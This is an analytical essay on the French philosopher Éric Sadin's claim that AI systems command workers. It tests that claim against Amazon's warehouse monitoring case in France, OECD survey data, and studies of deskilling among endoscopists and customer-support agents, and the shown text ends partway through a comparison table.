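# Éric Sadin on AI, algorithmic management and work

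## Who Éric Sadin is and why he says AI gives orders

Éric Sadin is a French philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009, and he often writes about work in them. In an interview with the journalist Eduardo Febbro, which the Brazilian institute IHU Unisinos (2020) published in Portuguese translation, he complained that people had spent ten years asking how many jobs AI would destroy but had said very little about the new management methods it had already brought into companies. He argues that AI systems tell the people who keep their jobs what to do, and take over the skill and judgement that made the work their own.

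Researchers who study work call much of what Sadin attacks "algorithmic management", meaning the use of software to assign, time, monitor and evaluate work, in place of or alongside a human manager. A program that draws up a shop's shifts does a little of this. Sadin mostly uses his own terms. When Carmona (2020) interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper Clarín, Carmona wrote of "algorithmic management", while Sadin talked about truth and about people receiving instructions from machines. His claim is also broader than the research term, because it starts with drivers and shoppers and only then turns to employees.

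### Books and readers

Sadin's first book in this line, *Surveillance globale* (2009), dealt with databases, geolocation and biometrics. Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, finds the core of Sadin's philosophy in four later books: *L'humanité augmentée*, *La vie algorithmique*, *La silicolonisation du monde* and *L'intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018). In the 2018 book, subtitled "anatomy of a radical antihumanism", Sadin works out why he thinks AI gives orders.

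The other book most relevant to work is *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (October 2025), which appeared in Spanish as *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (2026). In it, Sadin turns to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on instruction. He treats the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a threshold in human history, because people could now hand over tasks that had required their own intellectual and creative abilities. One of the book's five parts is about work, and in its title Sadin calls full automation a crime against *Homo faber*, "man the maker", the idea that people become themselves by making and doing things.

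Sadin has an unusually wide readership in Latin America for a French essayist. Febbro, then Paris correspondent of the Argentine newspaper Página/12, first proposed an interview in 2013, Sadin recalled in a talk reported by IHU Unisinos (2023). That was four years before a book by Sadin came out in Spanish. Caja Negra, a publisher in Buenos Aires, has since published at least five of his books. Much of the scholarly response to him comes from Chile, Argentina and Spain.

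In France, three of Sadin's books have sold more than 15,000 copies each, according to the press sheet for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (L'Échappée, 2025). He also started the "counter-summit" on AI held in Paris in February 2025, at the same time as the French government's international summit. Libération (2025) reported that some see him as a prophet of doom and others as an exceptionally clear-sighted whistleblower.

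### From storing information to calling for obedience

Sadin holds that the role of digital systems changed around 2010. Until then, he told Febbro, they were tools for keeping, indexing and handling information. With a library catalogue, for example, the reader looks up a record and decides what to do with it.

What Sadin calls the expert appraisal of reality came next. His example is Waze, the navigation app. Drivers using a road map had to choose the best route themselves, relying on their own awareness of the road. Waze compares the possible routes and picks one faster than any driver could think it through, using traffic data that no driver could collect at the wheel. Ramírez Figueroa, reviewing *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, the Spanish edition of the 2018 book, reports that it also uses the Waze example, with the date 2008, so "around 2010" is approximate.

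*Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad* (Arroyo, 2025) sets out Sadin's reasons for seeing AI as more than a better tool. In his account, earlier tools extended the body's reach, whereas AI systems imitate the brain's capacity to assess a situation and draw a conclusion. The imitation is partial, since each system covers only particular tasks, but its makers want it to outperform the brain at those tasks and to start actions by itself.

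Sadin then moves from appraisal to truth, using the Greek word *aletheia*, which philosophers often translate as "unveiling". Andrada-Zurita (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, quotes his definition from the book, the showing of how things really are, beyond their appearances. Sadin says AI has become an "aletheic power", meaning that people now take its output as the actual state of affairs rather than as one opinion among several.

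Sadin links this to obedience by distinguishing exactness from truth. He told Carmona that an exact statement is meant only to reproduce an objective state, whereas stating a truth in itself calls on people to adjust what they do. Díaz Rodríguez (2020), reviewing *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, quotes almost the same words from the book, where Sadin writes that every stated truth conceals "a performative dimension". Philosophers call speech performative when it does something as well as describing something, as a promise does. Sadin compares the effect of stating a truth to that of religious dogma, which is stated as fact and so instructs the faithful how to live.

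Sadin uses the phrase "power of command" for his claim that AI systems state what is true with such authority that people feel bound to act on it. In the translation by IHU Unisinos, he says "it is the first time in the history of technology" that systems have had the power to command. He adds that the commands serve private interests, or a wish to run society more efficiently. His focus on command sets him apart from critics who worry mainly about privacy. D'Addario (2020), writing on the book for Página/12, quotes him as saying that the aim of these systems is to influence behaviour, not to watch it.

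Sadin's argument is weakest where it moves from truth to obedience. Many truths, such as the height of Mont Blanc, don't require anyone to do anything. "The left-hand road is quicker" implies "turn left" only for a driver who wants to arrive soon, so the instruction depends on an aim as well as a fact. Díaz Rodríguez calls Sadin's idea of truth very crude, and on this point it's hard to disagree. Sadin makes a better argument elsewhere in the same book, that engineers build these systems to steer action. If so, the aim is already built into the product, and his argument doesn't need to rely on the nature of truth in general.

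### Three stages of command

Sadin told Febbro that the power of command has three levels. The mildest is the inciting stage, where the system makes suggestions. He dates this stage to the iPhone and to apps that used the phone's location to recommend things, and he thinks its purpose was to get people to consume. One of his examples is a connected mirror from L'Oréal that analyses the user's face and recommends a product or a rest in the mountains.

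At the imperative stage, the system decides a person's case, as in hiring, credit or insurance. At the coercive stage, it measures people continuously and dictates their actions. Sadin finds this stage mainly at work and uses Amazon as an example.

| Stage | What the system does | Who receives the "command" |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting | Suggests | The user, who can ignore it |
| Imperative | Decides a case | The employee who applies the decision |
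| Coercive | Measures and dictates | The worker under measurement |

The right-hand column is an addition to Sadin's scheme, which needs it because the word "command" changes meaning from one row to the next. A person can walk away from the mirror. An applicant gets no instruction from a credit score. The bank's employee receives the score and is the one who obeys it, if anyone does, while the applicant lives with the result. The coercive stage is the only one where the same person receives the instruction and risks something by ignoring it.

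Sadin doesn't keep strictly to the scheme either. Some weeks later he described to Carmona a range from an inciting level to a "prescriptive" one, with hiring at the prescriptive end, and he called the whole change in technology the "imperative turn". The three stages are best read as a rough scale of how free a person still is to refuse.

### Can a recommendation be an order?

The obvious objection is that a driver can ignore Waze without being fined, and the app will work out another route. "This way takes 22 minutes" is also a prediction, which can turn out false, while an order is neither true nor false. An order normally needs someone with the authority to give it and a penalty for refusing, and the inciting stage has neither. Ramírez Figueroa raises a related doubt about whether help with decisions is bad in itself. He thinks people may well welcome the help, and that the problems begin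 with control and the replacement of human judgement.

Sadin can answer by pointing to the authority of these systems. An app does not need to threaten a driver who believes its information about traffic is better than hers, because refusing would seem to her more like foolishness than freedom. In a passage that Ramírez Figueroa quotes, Sadin writes that the systems do not confront and frighten people, but seem "close and devoted" and slip into daily life as discreetly as possible. If so, the driver may never notice an order and consider whether to follow it. Sadin keeps to this view in *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, where he writes of technologies "of superiority to ourselves" that point out the correct gestures faster than people can, and in theory more reliably.

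His other answer is speed. Sadin speaks of a "kairos power", from the Greek for the opportune moment. Pizarro Contreras explains it as the capacity to respond at once to every event and to adjust when a person rejects a suggestion, so that the next one fits better. Each rejection therefore helps make the next suggestion harder to refuse. Speed also makes suggestions hard to check, since a driver who stopped to verify the route would miss the turning. Sadin told Febbro that the pace of development denies people the right to decide freely, amid contradictory views.

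These replies are reasonable, but they change the claim. Sadin began with a claim about what a stated truth is and ends with the claim that people mostly comply. Researchers could test the second claim by measuring how often drivers leave the suggested route or bank employees overrule a score. Sadin argues from examples, and both Díaz Rodríguez and Andrada-Zurita fault the 2018 book for relying on newspaper articles. The speed argument is also incomplete, because a driver who has no time to check the app at a junction can still learn, over some months in a familiar town, where it tends to go wrong.

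The objection is therefore strong at the inciting stage, but much weaker once somebody attaches consequences to refusal, as an employer can. At work, a prediction of how long a task should take becomes a target, and a worker who misses it has to explain why, so we can call it an order without relying on a theory of truth.

### The charge of radical antihumanism

Even if people comply and get home sooner, Sadin objects that AI is antihumanist. He makes this charge in his subtitle, and was already making it in an interview with the Argentine newspaper Río Negro (2017). In French philosophy, "antihumanism" usually refers to thinkers of the 1960s who denied that the free human subject explains history or meaning. Sadin means something more practical. He told Febbro that AI is antihumanist because it limits people's capacity to evaluate and choose freely, and he contrasts it with the Enlightenment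 idea of a sovereign individual. In an article for Página/12, he wrote that the human figure must now "submit to the equations of its own artefacts" (Sadin 2018, quoted from the Portuguese translation).

For Sadin, the harm is that people no longer have to commit themselves. He doesn't claim that the machines will destroy anyone. In a passage D'Addario quotes, Sadin says that we expect processors to free us from the ancient burden of having to take a position at every moment and answer for it. He adds that this burden was until recently the salt of life.

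Sutherland (2025), in *Technocritique and its limits*, judges Sadin's polemics a useful corrective to more celebratory accounts of AI, but objects that they rest on a humanism Sadin has hardly examined. Sadin measures every technology against an ideal of self-determination taken from the European tradition. Pizarro Contreras objects more specifically that Sadin defends human autonomy without saying exactly what it is, and never reconciles this defense with his claim that people have a lasting passion for ease. A driver who leaves the route to Waze to think about something else is also making a choice, and Sadin offers no clear way of distinguishing that choice from a surrender of autonomy.

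He is more definite about work. In a line that Díaz Rodríguez quotes, he writes that the humanism he defends consists in favouring "the full expressiveness of each of us" in carrying out our tasks. Willing surrender is also less of a puzzle at work, since the employer, not the worker, normally chooses the system.

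## Work under the system's orders: warehouses, deliveries, call centres and hiring

Sadin thinks the coercive stage deserves far more research and protest than it gets. In the May 2020 interview that IHU Unisinos published in translation, he told Febbro that Amazon's employees take their orders from signals instead of a boss, and that this reduces them to robots "of flesh and bone". Two months later, he told Cortes (2020) of the Spanish newspaper El País that sensors measure workers' gestures and efficiency and also determine which gestures they have to make, which he called a mockery of human integrity and dignity. Cortes reports that Sadin worries most about work, especially about a way of organising people that leaves no room for disagreement.

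In the introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, Sadin extends the list to the "invisible" people who keep algorithmic systems running: logistics staff, couriers, drivers for ride apps, call-centre operators and click workers. Click workers do small online tasks such as labelling images, and Sadin places them in the countries of the South. Here he complains mostly about insecurity, unsustainable pace and very low pay. These complaints are serious, but they are separate from his complaint about workers taking orders from a system. A company could pay its couriers well and give them plenty of time, yet still allow them no say in how they work.

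### Hiring without an interviewer

Sadin's hiring example belongs to the imperative stage. Cortes retells the example, which Sadin uses to introduce his 2018 book. A woman applies for a job through Pymetrics, a platform that tests applicants. Following instructions on her phone, she taps the screen when a red dot appears, sings a tune and recites the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions, and she sees and hears no human. Soon afterwards she gets a notification that she has not reached the next round.

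Sadin admits that this saves recruiters from reading many applications. But he worries about applicants who stutter but would be good at the job, or who answer slowly because they think before they speak. He had already told Febbro about human resources robots that talk to candidates and pick the best of four or five by criteria such as obedience, creativity and hard work.

The stutter example is an objection to the test's accuracy. A better test could allow for a stutter, and human interviewers misjudge people who stutter too. But even an accurate test would leave the applicant with nobody to talk to. An interviewer puzzled by a long pause can ask about it, and the applicant can explain. Not every interviewer bothers, so she loses a chance to be heard, and sometimes only a small one. Sadin was fairly cautious about all this in 2020, when he told Cortes that humans were still in control and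 that three years might change everything.

### The argument in four steps

Sadin's remarks about Amazon are short, and he doesn't set them out as an argument. The argument below is a reconstruction from what he told Febbro and Cortes, and the numbering and wording are not his.

1. The system measures the worker and issues the next instruction.
2. The instruction passes for truth, although economic interests define it.
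3. Truth leaves no room for disagreement.
4. Work is collective and proceeds by differing opinions.

Therefore the worker loses their say in the work.

Sadin's argument should apply to a warehouse picker whose scanner displays the next item to collect and times him. If it applies equally well to a van driver using a navigation app, something is wrong with the argument, because her employer doesn't mind which way she goes and she can ignore the app whenever she likes.

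### What the scanner measures

The first premise is true in both cases. The app tracks the van and displays the next turn. In Amazon's French warehouses, employees use scanners to identify themselves and receive instructions, and Amazon uses the same scanners to collect data on their activity continuously, according to *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*, a note by the law firm BCLP. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, counts 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

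However, Sadin overstates what this equipment does. A scanner records that a picker scanned a box at 10.42, but not how he bent down to reach it, so it sets the order and pace of his work more than his gestures. According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon also can't fully monitor some tasks through scanners, such as moving bins, checking for process errors and training new employees.

Amazon's warehouse workers still have a boss as well as signals, and a picker can at least argue with a boss. The French data regulator, CNIL, investigated these warehouses, and its *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes supervisors who use the figures to coach people or move them to other tasks.

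Foremen told workers how to move long before scanners existed. Sadin accepts a version of this point, and his 2025 book traces the process back to the steam engine and large-scale production, which turned workers into cogs in a mechanism. So he needs to explain what AI adds. CNIL offers an answer in its reasons for the size of Amazon's fine. It distinguishes the scanners from traditional monitoring because they cover so much of the work and never stop. A foreman supervising thirty people can't watch most of them at any given moment.

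### Who decides that ten minutes is too long?

The second premise combines a claim about economic interests with a claim about truth. Amazon's own statement readily supports the claim about interests. When a customer places an order, Amazon's system finds the closest warehouse that holds the item. It works out from the promised delivery time when the parcel has to leave, then sorts all customers' orders by priority. The promised delivery times therefore help determine which item a worker is told to collect next. Amazon says workers also benefit, because the system lets it balance the size of teams and keep the work manageable.

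The claim about truth is harder to defend, because an order such as "Collect this item next" doesn't state a fact. "This scanner has been idle for eleven minutes" does, but somebody still has to decide that eleven minutes is too long.

That decision was at the centre of the French case. In December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million. It held that three of the company's indicators were illegal:

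| Indicator | What it flagged, according to CNIL |
|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| Idle time | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more |
| Latency under ten minutes | A scanner interruption of between one and ten minutes |

CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system. It objected that indicators drawn from the scanners kept workers under "continuous pressure" and might require them to justify even a very short interruption. It also faulted Amazon for keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough to assess and train workers. Part of the fine was for video surveillance, which Amazon had not properly told staff and visitors about. CNIL noted that the constraints on employees contributed directly to the company's economic gains, a point close to Sadin's complaint.

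Amazon replied that CNIL had its facts wrong and that such systems are standard in the industry. It said the Stow Machine Gun indicator was meant to identify people storing goods too fast, so that they had time to inspect each item and adopt a safe posture, and that the idle-time indicator helped teams spot supply chain breakdowns and safety hazards. Amazon nevertheless promised to drop the Stow Machine Gun indicator and to raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to thirty.

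The promise is evidence that the threshold was not a fact about work, since the company could triple the figure only because it had chosen it. The obvious objection to Sadin, that employers rather than machines set the targets, is therefore correct, and he partly concedes it in his own phrase about economic interests.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million on appeal. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court held that the indicators did not go beyond what the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions. But it upheld the finding against storing the indicators indiscriminately for 31 days.

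The trade news site PPC Land gives the court's reasons in *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The Stow Machine Gun indicator set no speed for workers to reach and applied to only one of the four tasks workers do directly with the scanner. Idle time counted only after more than ten consecutive minutes and did not affect legal breaks. The court also interpreted the latency indicator more narrowly than CNIL had, describing it as covering the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

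Anyone who cites the original fine as proof that Amazon's monitoring was excessive now has to account for this judgment. But it doesn't refute Sadin, because the court was considering whether the monitoring was proportionate under data protection law, and a proportionate system can still leave workers with no influence over their targets.

The second premise therefore needs to be revised. The app's suggested route mostly serves the driver's own interest in arriving early, and she may well accept it as the truth about the traffic. The picker's instructions serve the company's interests, and he can follow them without accepting them as true. He may think the ten-minute limit is absurd but obey it because a supervisor will ask about the gap.

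### Can the picker disagree?

The third premise is false as it stands, because people often dispute and check supposed truths. The driver can disagree with her app by taking another road, which adds a few minutes to her trip. Disagreeing is harder for the picker because his employer keeps the record and can act on it. Truth doesn't explain the difference, since a traffic forecast can be called true at least as plausibly as a queue of orders.

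Pickers can still disagree through other channels. CNIL opened its investigations after press reports about the warehouses, and it received complaints from employees. Amazon offered to change the threshold during these proceedings. But they were too slow to be much help to someone who finds today's pace too fast. PPC Land dates the inspections to November 2019, just over six years before the final ruling.

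Workers also push back inside the warehouse. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) draw on two years of ethnographic research on Amazon's fulfilment centres to examine how workers react to managers and to the productivity measures imposed on them. The "work games" are the ways workers manoeuvre within a system they didn't design, which suggests that they are not robots of flesh and bone who simply follow instructions.

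The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis made the more general argument behind this. He held that capitalist firms try to reduce workers to carrying out instructions, but depend on them to do more, because no set of instructions covers everything that happens in a workplace. Production would stop if workers did only what the instructions said, and trade unions exploit this when they "work to rule". In a warehouse, someone has to notice the crushed box or the item in the wrong bin and decide what to do about it. If Castoriadis is right, Sadin overestimates management's control over workers by describing what managers want as if they had already achieved it.

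Besonías (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, a blog post on the 2025 book. He finds Sadin somewhat determinist about the structures that shape people's lives, and thinks Sadin casts people as passive victims. He adds that Sadin forgets how much technical progress has improved people's lives, including their working conditions.

Sadin does have a reply, since he told Febbro that these systems learn and develop, and so will gain power. A trick that works this month may show up in the data next month, and the company can then block it. Workers can also evade a rule without having any say in it. A picker who finds a way to keep his idle time under ten minutes gets a rest, but the limit is still ten minutes. The evidence of resistance therefore counts heavily against the phrase "robots of flesh and bone" and much less against the conclusion that workers lose their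 say.

### Work as something people do together

Sadin told Cortes that the defining feature of work is its collective character: several people with different opinions make decisions and find solutions. This describes an editorial meeting well, but not the van driver, who spends most of the day alone in her cab. Pickers who worked from a clerk's paper list probably had few discussions about which shelf to visit first, either. The fourth premise is false as a description of work in general, but Sadin needs it as an ideal, that people who do a job should have some part in deciding how to do it. His argument then doesn't depend on warehouse workers having discussed such decisions in the past.

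Some workers may not mind having an algorithm assign their tasks instead of a person. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, reports on a 2019 field experiment at a warehouse in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba's network. The researchers studied 50 pickers, who didn't know the experiment's purpose and worked through lists of about 20 items at a time. Assigning the work by algorithm raised productivity substantially without alienating the pickers. The experiment was small and took place in one warehouse, but it poses a difficulty for Sadin, who treats orders from a machine as an affront to dignity in themselves. However, the pickers were paid by the hour, so working faster did not by itself raise their pay. The fact that they weren't alienated also doesn't show that they had any influence over the lists.

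Lauersen, Larsen and Jakobsen, of Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment, study warehouse workers who receive instructions through headsets in real time. Their group found that this method spreads the lifting unevenly, and that workers who lift the heaviest loads have a higher risk of low-back pain. The finding supports Sadin's suspicion that such instructions serve someone other than the worker who follows them.

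The remedy proposed by Lauersen and colleagues gives Sadin less support. They are developing an "Ergorithm", a method for warehouse software that shares out the lifting more evenly and gives employees some influence over the work. If it succeeds, workers could take instructions from a system and still have a say in how it distributes the load. Whether they have that say would then depend on what the employer chooses to install, and the third premise would be false even in the warehouse.

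### Beyond the warehouse

Amazon is an extreme case, and Sadin offers little evidence about how common such systems are. For a later survey, published in 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The table shows the share who said yes; the European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

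| | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures don't measure how widespread the coercive stage is, because the OECD's definition includes software that allocates work schedules, and many of the tools involve no AI. Only 14% of managers across all countries reported tools that sanction poor performance, compared with 23% who reported tools that reward good performance. The American figures are closest to what Sadin describes, since more than three-quarters of managers there said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools.

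Of the managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes to more information, speed and autonomy. This doesn't fit Sadin's picture of an organisation run entirely by machines. The software seems to have strengthened the managers' position, but the OECD didn't ask the people under them how it affected them.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools still had at least one concern. Some 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% thought that workers' physical and mental health lacked adequate protection, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations. Sadin has a point here that doesn't rely on his theory of truth, because if the supervisor can't explain a target, the picker who challenges it gets no answer, even though somebody in the company chose it.

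The other jobs on Sadin's list fall between the driver and the picker. A courier may be free to choose her own streets, like the driver, but still have to meet the delivery time in the app, like the picker. How free she is to turn down a delivery depends on whether the company offers her less work afterwards. A click worker who has to label the next image before a timer runs out is close to the picker, with the added difficulty that the supervisor may be on another continent.

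Software can monitor more of the work in a call centre than a scanner does in a warehouse, because the work consists of talking. One of the 15 tools in the OECD's survey monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. European firms are less likely to use such tools than ones that record working time or completed tasks. An operator who drops the script to calm an upset caller may score badly even though she is doing the job well, and she needs someone she can explain that to.

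Managers at almost two-thirds of the firms that use algorithmic management say the firm consults workers or their representatives about it. Workers may have the most influence before a company installs these tools. When the OECD asked managers at firms without them why they had none, high cost was the leading reason in every country surveyed, and staff resistance came second in every country except the United States.

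## The loss of skill and judgement

Sadin thinks that people eventually lose their skill as well as control over their work, though a warehouse picker with no say over his targets may at first be as good at his job as before. The introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos* traces this loss over two centuries. Sadin calls it dispossession, by which he means that most people have less and less chance to use their own faculties, at work and in daily life.

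### The nightingales and the tacit contract

Sadin opens with a fable about nightingales, who learn to sing by listening to their elders, practising, and competing with each other in fine weather. One morning a few of them announce that they have invented automata that produce songs on request, so no bird has to practise scales again. Most seize on the invention at once. They say it will free their time for other activities, though nobody ever learns which. Sadin's moral is that even the talented will give up what brings them joy and recognition if they can sit back instead.

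In Sadin's account, a worker before the steam engine was an agent with tools, who used head and hands on many tasks, usually in a small community whose members relied on each other. Large-scale production then needed workers to keep machines running, and large numbers of people had to accept this role to survive. Sadin would rename the Industrial Revolution "the first era of the dispossession of the masses".

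Sadin cites two nineteenth-century writers, Karl Marx and William Morris. Marx used "alienation" to describe the condition of workers who no longer recognise themselves in what they make or in the activity of making it. Morris, an English designer and socialist, urged people to cultivate their talents and thought craft work offered the best conditions for doing so. Sadin is closer to Morris because he is mainly concerned with skill itself, whereas even a highly skilled worker can be alienated in Marx's sense if someone else owns the product and controls the working day.

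Sadin argues that in the twentieth century people began to consent to the loss they had previously only endured. After the union struggles, they gained better housing, more purchasing power, paid holidays and public services. Sadin describes a "tacit contract" under which people give up the parts of themselves that let them act, and in return enjoy as much modern luxury as they can afford. The internet and the smartphone continued this exchange, and he thinks they hid what people were giving up, because people felt more independent as they used them. Digital assistants then extended the loss to judgement, and generative AI extended it to expression, the ability to speak in one's own name. Sadin thinks both thought and freedom depend on this ability.

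"Contract" is an odd word for part of this, because workers won paid holidays from employers, often by striking, and didn't offer their skills in exchange. The holidays also gave them time to use their faculties outside work. A machine operator with free weekends can build a boat, for example. Sadin ought to count such activities, since his definition of dispossession covers daily life as well as work.

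### What the gardener lost

Sébastien Navarro reviewed Sadin's book, largely favourably, in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, which À contretemps, a French journal of criticism, published in January 2026. He describes a man who looks after the green spaces in Navarro's village and was happily planning the educational panels for a future arboretum. The man's superior told him to drop it, saying that AI would do the job faster and much better.

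The gardener has lost an interesting part of his job, but he hasn't lost any skill yet. If his superior relented, he could start writing the panels tomorrow. After ten years without writing anything, he might be worse at it, which would be a different loss. To say that he could never recover the ability would be a further claim.

Sadin treats three claims as one, which he calls dispossession: that jobs come to need less skill, that people lose the skills they stop using, and that the loss is irreversible. Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check whether a job needs less skill by examining its tasks. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the tool. If the loss is permanent, tests should still detect it some time after the tool has been removed.

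### Jobs that need less skill

Some French tax officials have had an experience similar to the gardener's. Dreyfus (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle*, a special report for the magazine Santé & Travail, draws on a book by the union Solidaires Finances publiques. The officials used to detect fraud themselves but now have to keep to AI-generated lists, and they describe a sense of losing technical skill, expertise and meaning.

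This testimony, gathered by a union, is about how the officials feel, not how much fraud they could find on their own. But however they feel, an official who works from a list no longer decides where to look, which is a large part of detecting fraud. LaborIA, a research laboratory set up by the French labour ministry, uses almost Sadin's own word when it lists "a feeling of dispossession of professional identity" among the effects of AI at work.

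The report by Dreyfus also describes jobs that have changed in the opposite direction. Marc Malenfer of INRS, France's institute for workplace safety, points out that removing repetitive tasks leaves people with only the complex ones and takes away the moments they need to recover. When AI handles all the simple cases, a team of customer advisers is left with the difficult and hostile ones. These advisers may well be exhausted, but they probably need more skill than before, so Sadin's account of faculties falling idle doesn't describe them.

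Like Sadin, the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell argues that AI degrades work. His book *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025) takes its title from Taylorism, the method of splitting work into small, standard tasks so that managers decide how workers do them. According to Jarrige's *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, Carbonell examines journalists, oncologists and translators, and finds that AI simplifies and standardises jobs whatever qualifications they require. Translators, for example, increasingly correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own. Carbonell calls this "machinic dispossession". Jarrige is surprised that Carbonell never cites Sadin.

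Carbonell and Sadin disagree about the cause. Carbonell describes AI as a tool for degrading work "in the hands of companies", and places it in a long history of managers seeking control. Sadin puts more weight on people's taste for comfort and on utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which he thinks has become a general habit of judging everything by its practical benefits.

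The gardener and the tax officials fit Carbonell's explanation better, because their superiors changed their jobs and none of them gave up a skill for an easier life. Sadin can reply that AI also enters workplaces without any company strategy, through people who use it secretly. If a translator runs her own text through a chatbot to finish early, it is hard to blame management, and the comparison with the nightingales fits her fairly well. Sadin can also point out that his history begins with workers whom industry forced to adapt. But he then has two causes, compulsion and comfort, and he doesn't say how to tell which is at work in a given office.

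### The endoscopists who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they hand over to AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

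The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

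The study fits Sadin's argument closely, but it has a serious weakness. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

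One of the study's figures gives some support to the workload explanation. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it before it was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, but if loss of skill were the only cause, one would expect the software to have made up for that loss. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

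Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses up to August 2026 and treats the Polish result as a "signal" that calls for further research. He concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Sánchez's review also bears on judgement, which matters more to Sadin than spotting growths. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Doctors would presumably have done much better by obeying the model, so its "power of command" was weak here. However, Sánchez also reports experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a mistake, and wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. Together, the experiments suggest that doctors are bad at knowing when to defer to AI, which is a real problem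 of judgement but a more ordinary one than surrendering to it.

### The novices who got better

Customer support is a harder case for Sadin. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an assistant that suggests replies to support agents. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, summarises the working-paper version, which covered 5,179 agents. Productivity rose, customers were happier and fewer agents quit. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little. The transcripts suggest that weaker agents began to communicate more like stronger ones.

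*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba that gave a random group of agents access to a similar tool. At the start of a chat, the tool drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent can use, change or ignore. Agents with access worked faster and earned better ratings, but customers were just as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem.

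Weaker agents again gained most. The top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more returning customers. The most likely explanation is that the assistant interrupted a routine that already worked, rather than that it eroded their skill. Ni and colleagues found that the top agents used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it. When they did use it, they spent more time away from the chat and answered more slowly in its later stages.

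Sadin can reply that better output doesn't prove that an agent has become more skilled. A novice who pastes in a good apology hasn't necessarily learned to apologise, and Sadin would add that the words aren't her own. The Alibaba results can't settle this, because they come from chats in which the assistant was available. But a novice who sees hundreds of good replies may learn from them. Ni and colleagues read the earlier study as consistent with the assistant spreading the practices of more capable workers, and Sadin's history doesn't allow for the possibility that a machine could pass on a skill.

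The customers changed too, writing shorter, simpler messages, sending fewer pictures and more often just agreeing. One could call this a small dispossession, though most people would gladly give up describing a faulty product at length.

### Does a lost skill come back?

Sadin writes that once people begin to shed some of their attributes, the process becomes irreversible. He allows that certain individuals or groups can recover what was lost through fierce will, but only at the periphery. This exception makes the claim very hard to refute, because he can call any recovery peripheral. Morris, who taught himself tapestry weaving, would presumably count as peripheral too. Sadin supports the claim mostly with an adage, that we never get back what we lose of ourselves.

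A Norwegian trial has now tested a small version of it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table sets the results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish researchers counted those that found an adenoma, so the table is useful for following changes over time within each country but not for comparing the two.

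| Doctors | Before AI | AI period, with AI | AI period, without AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

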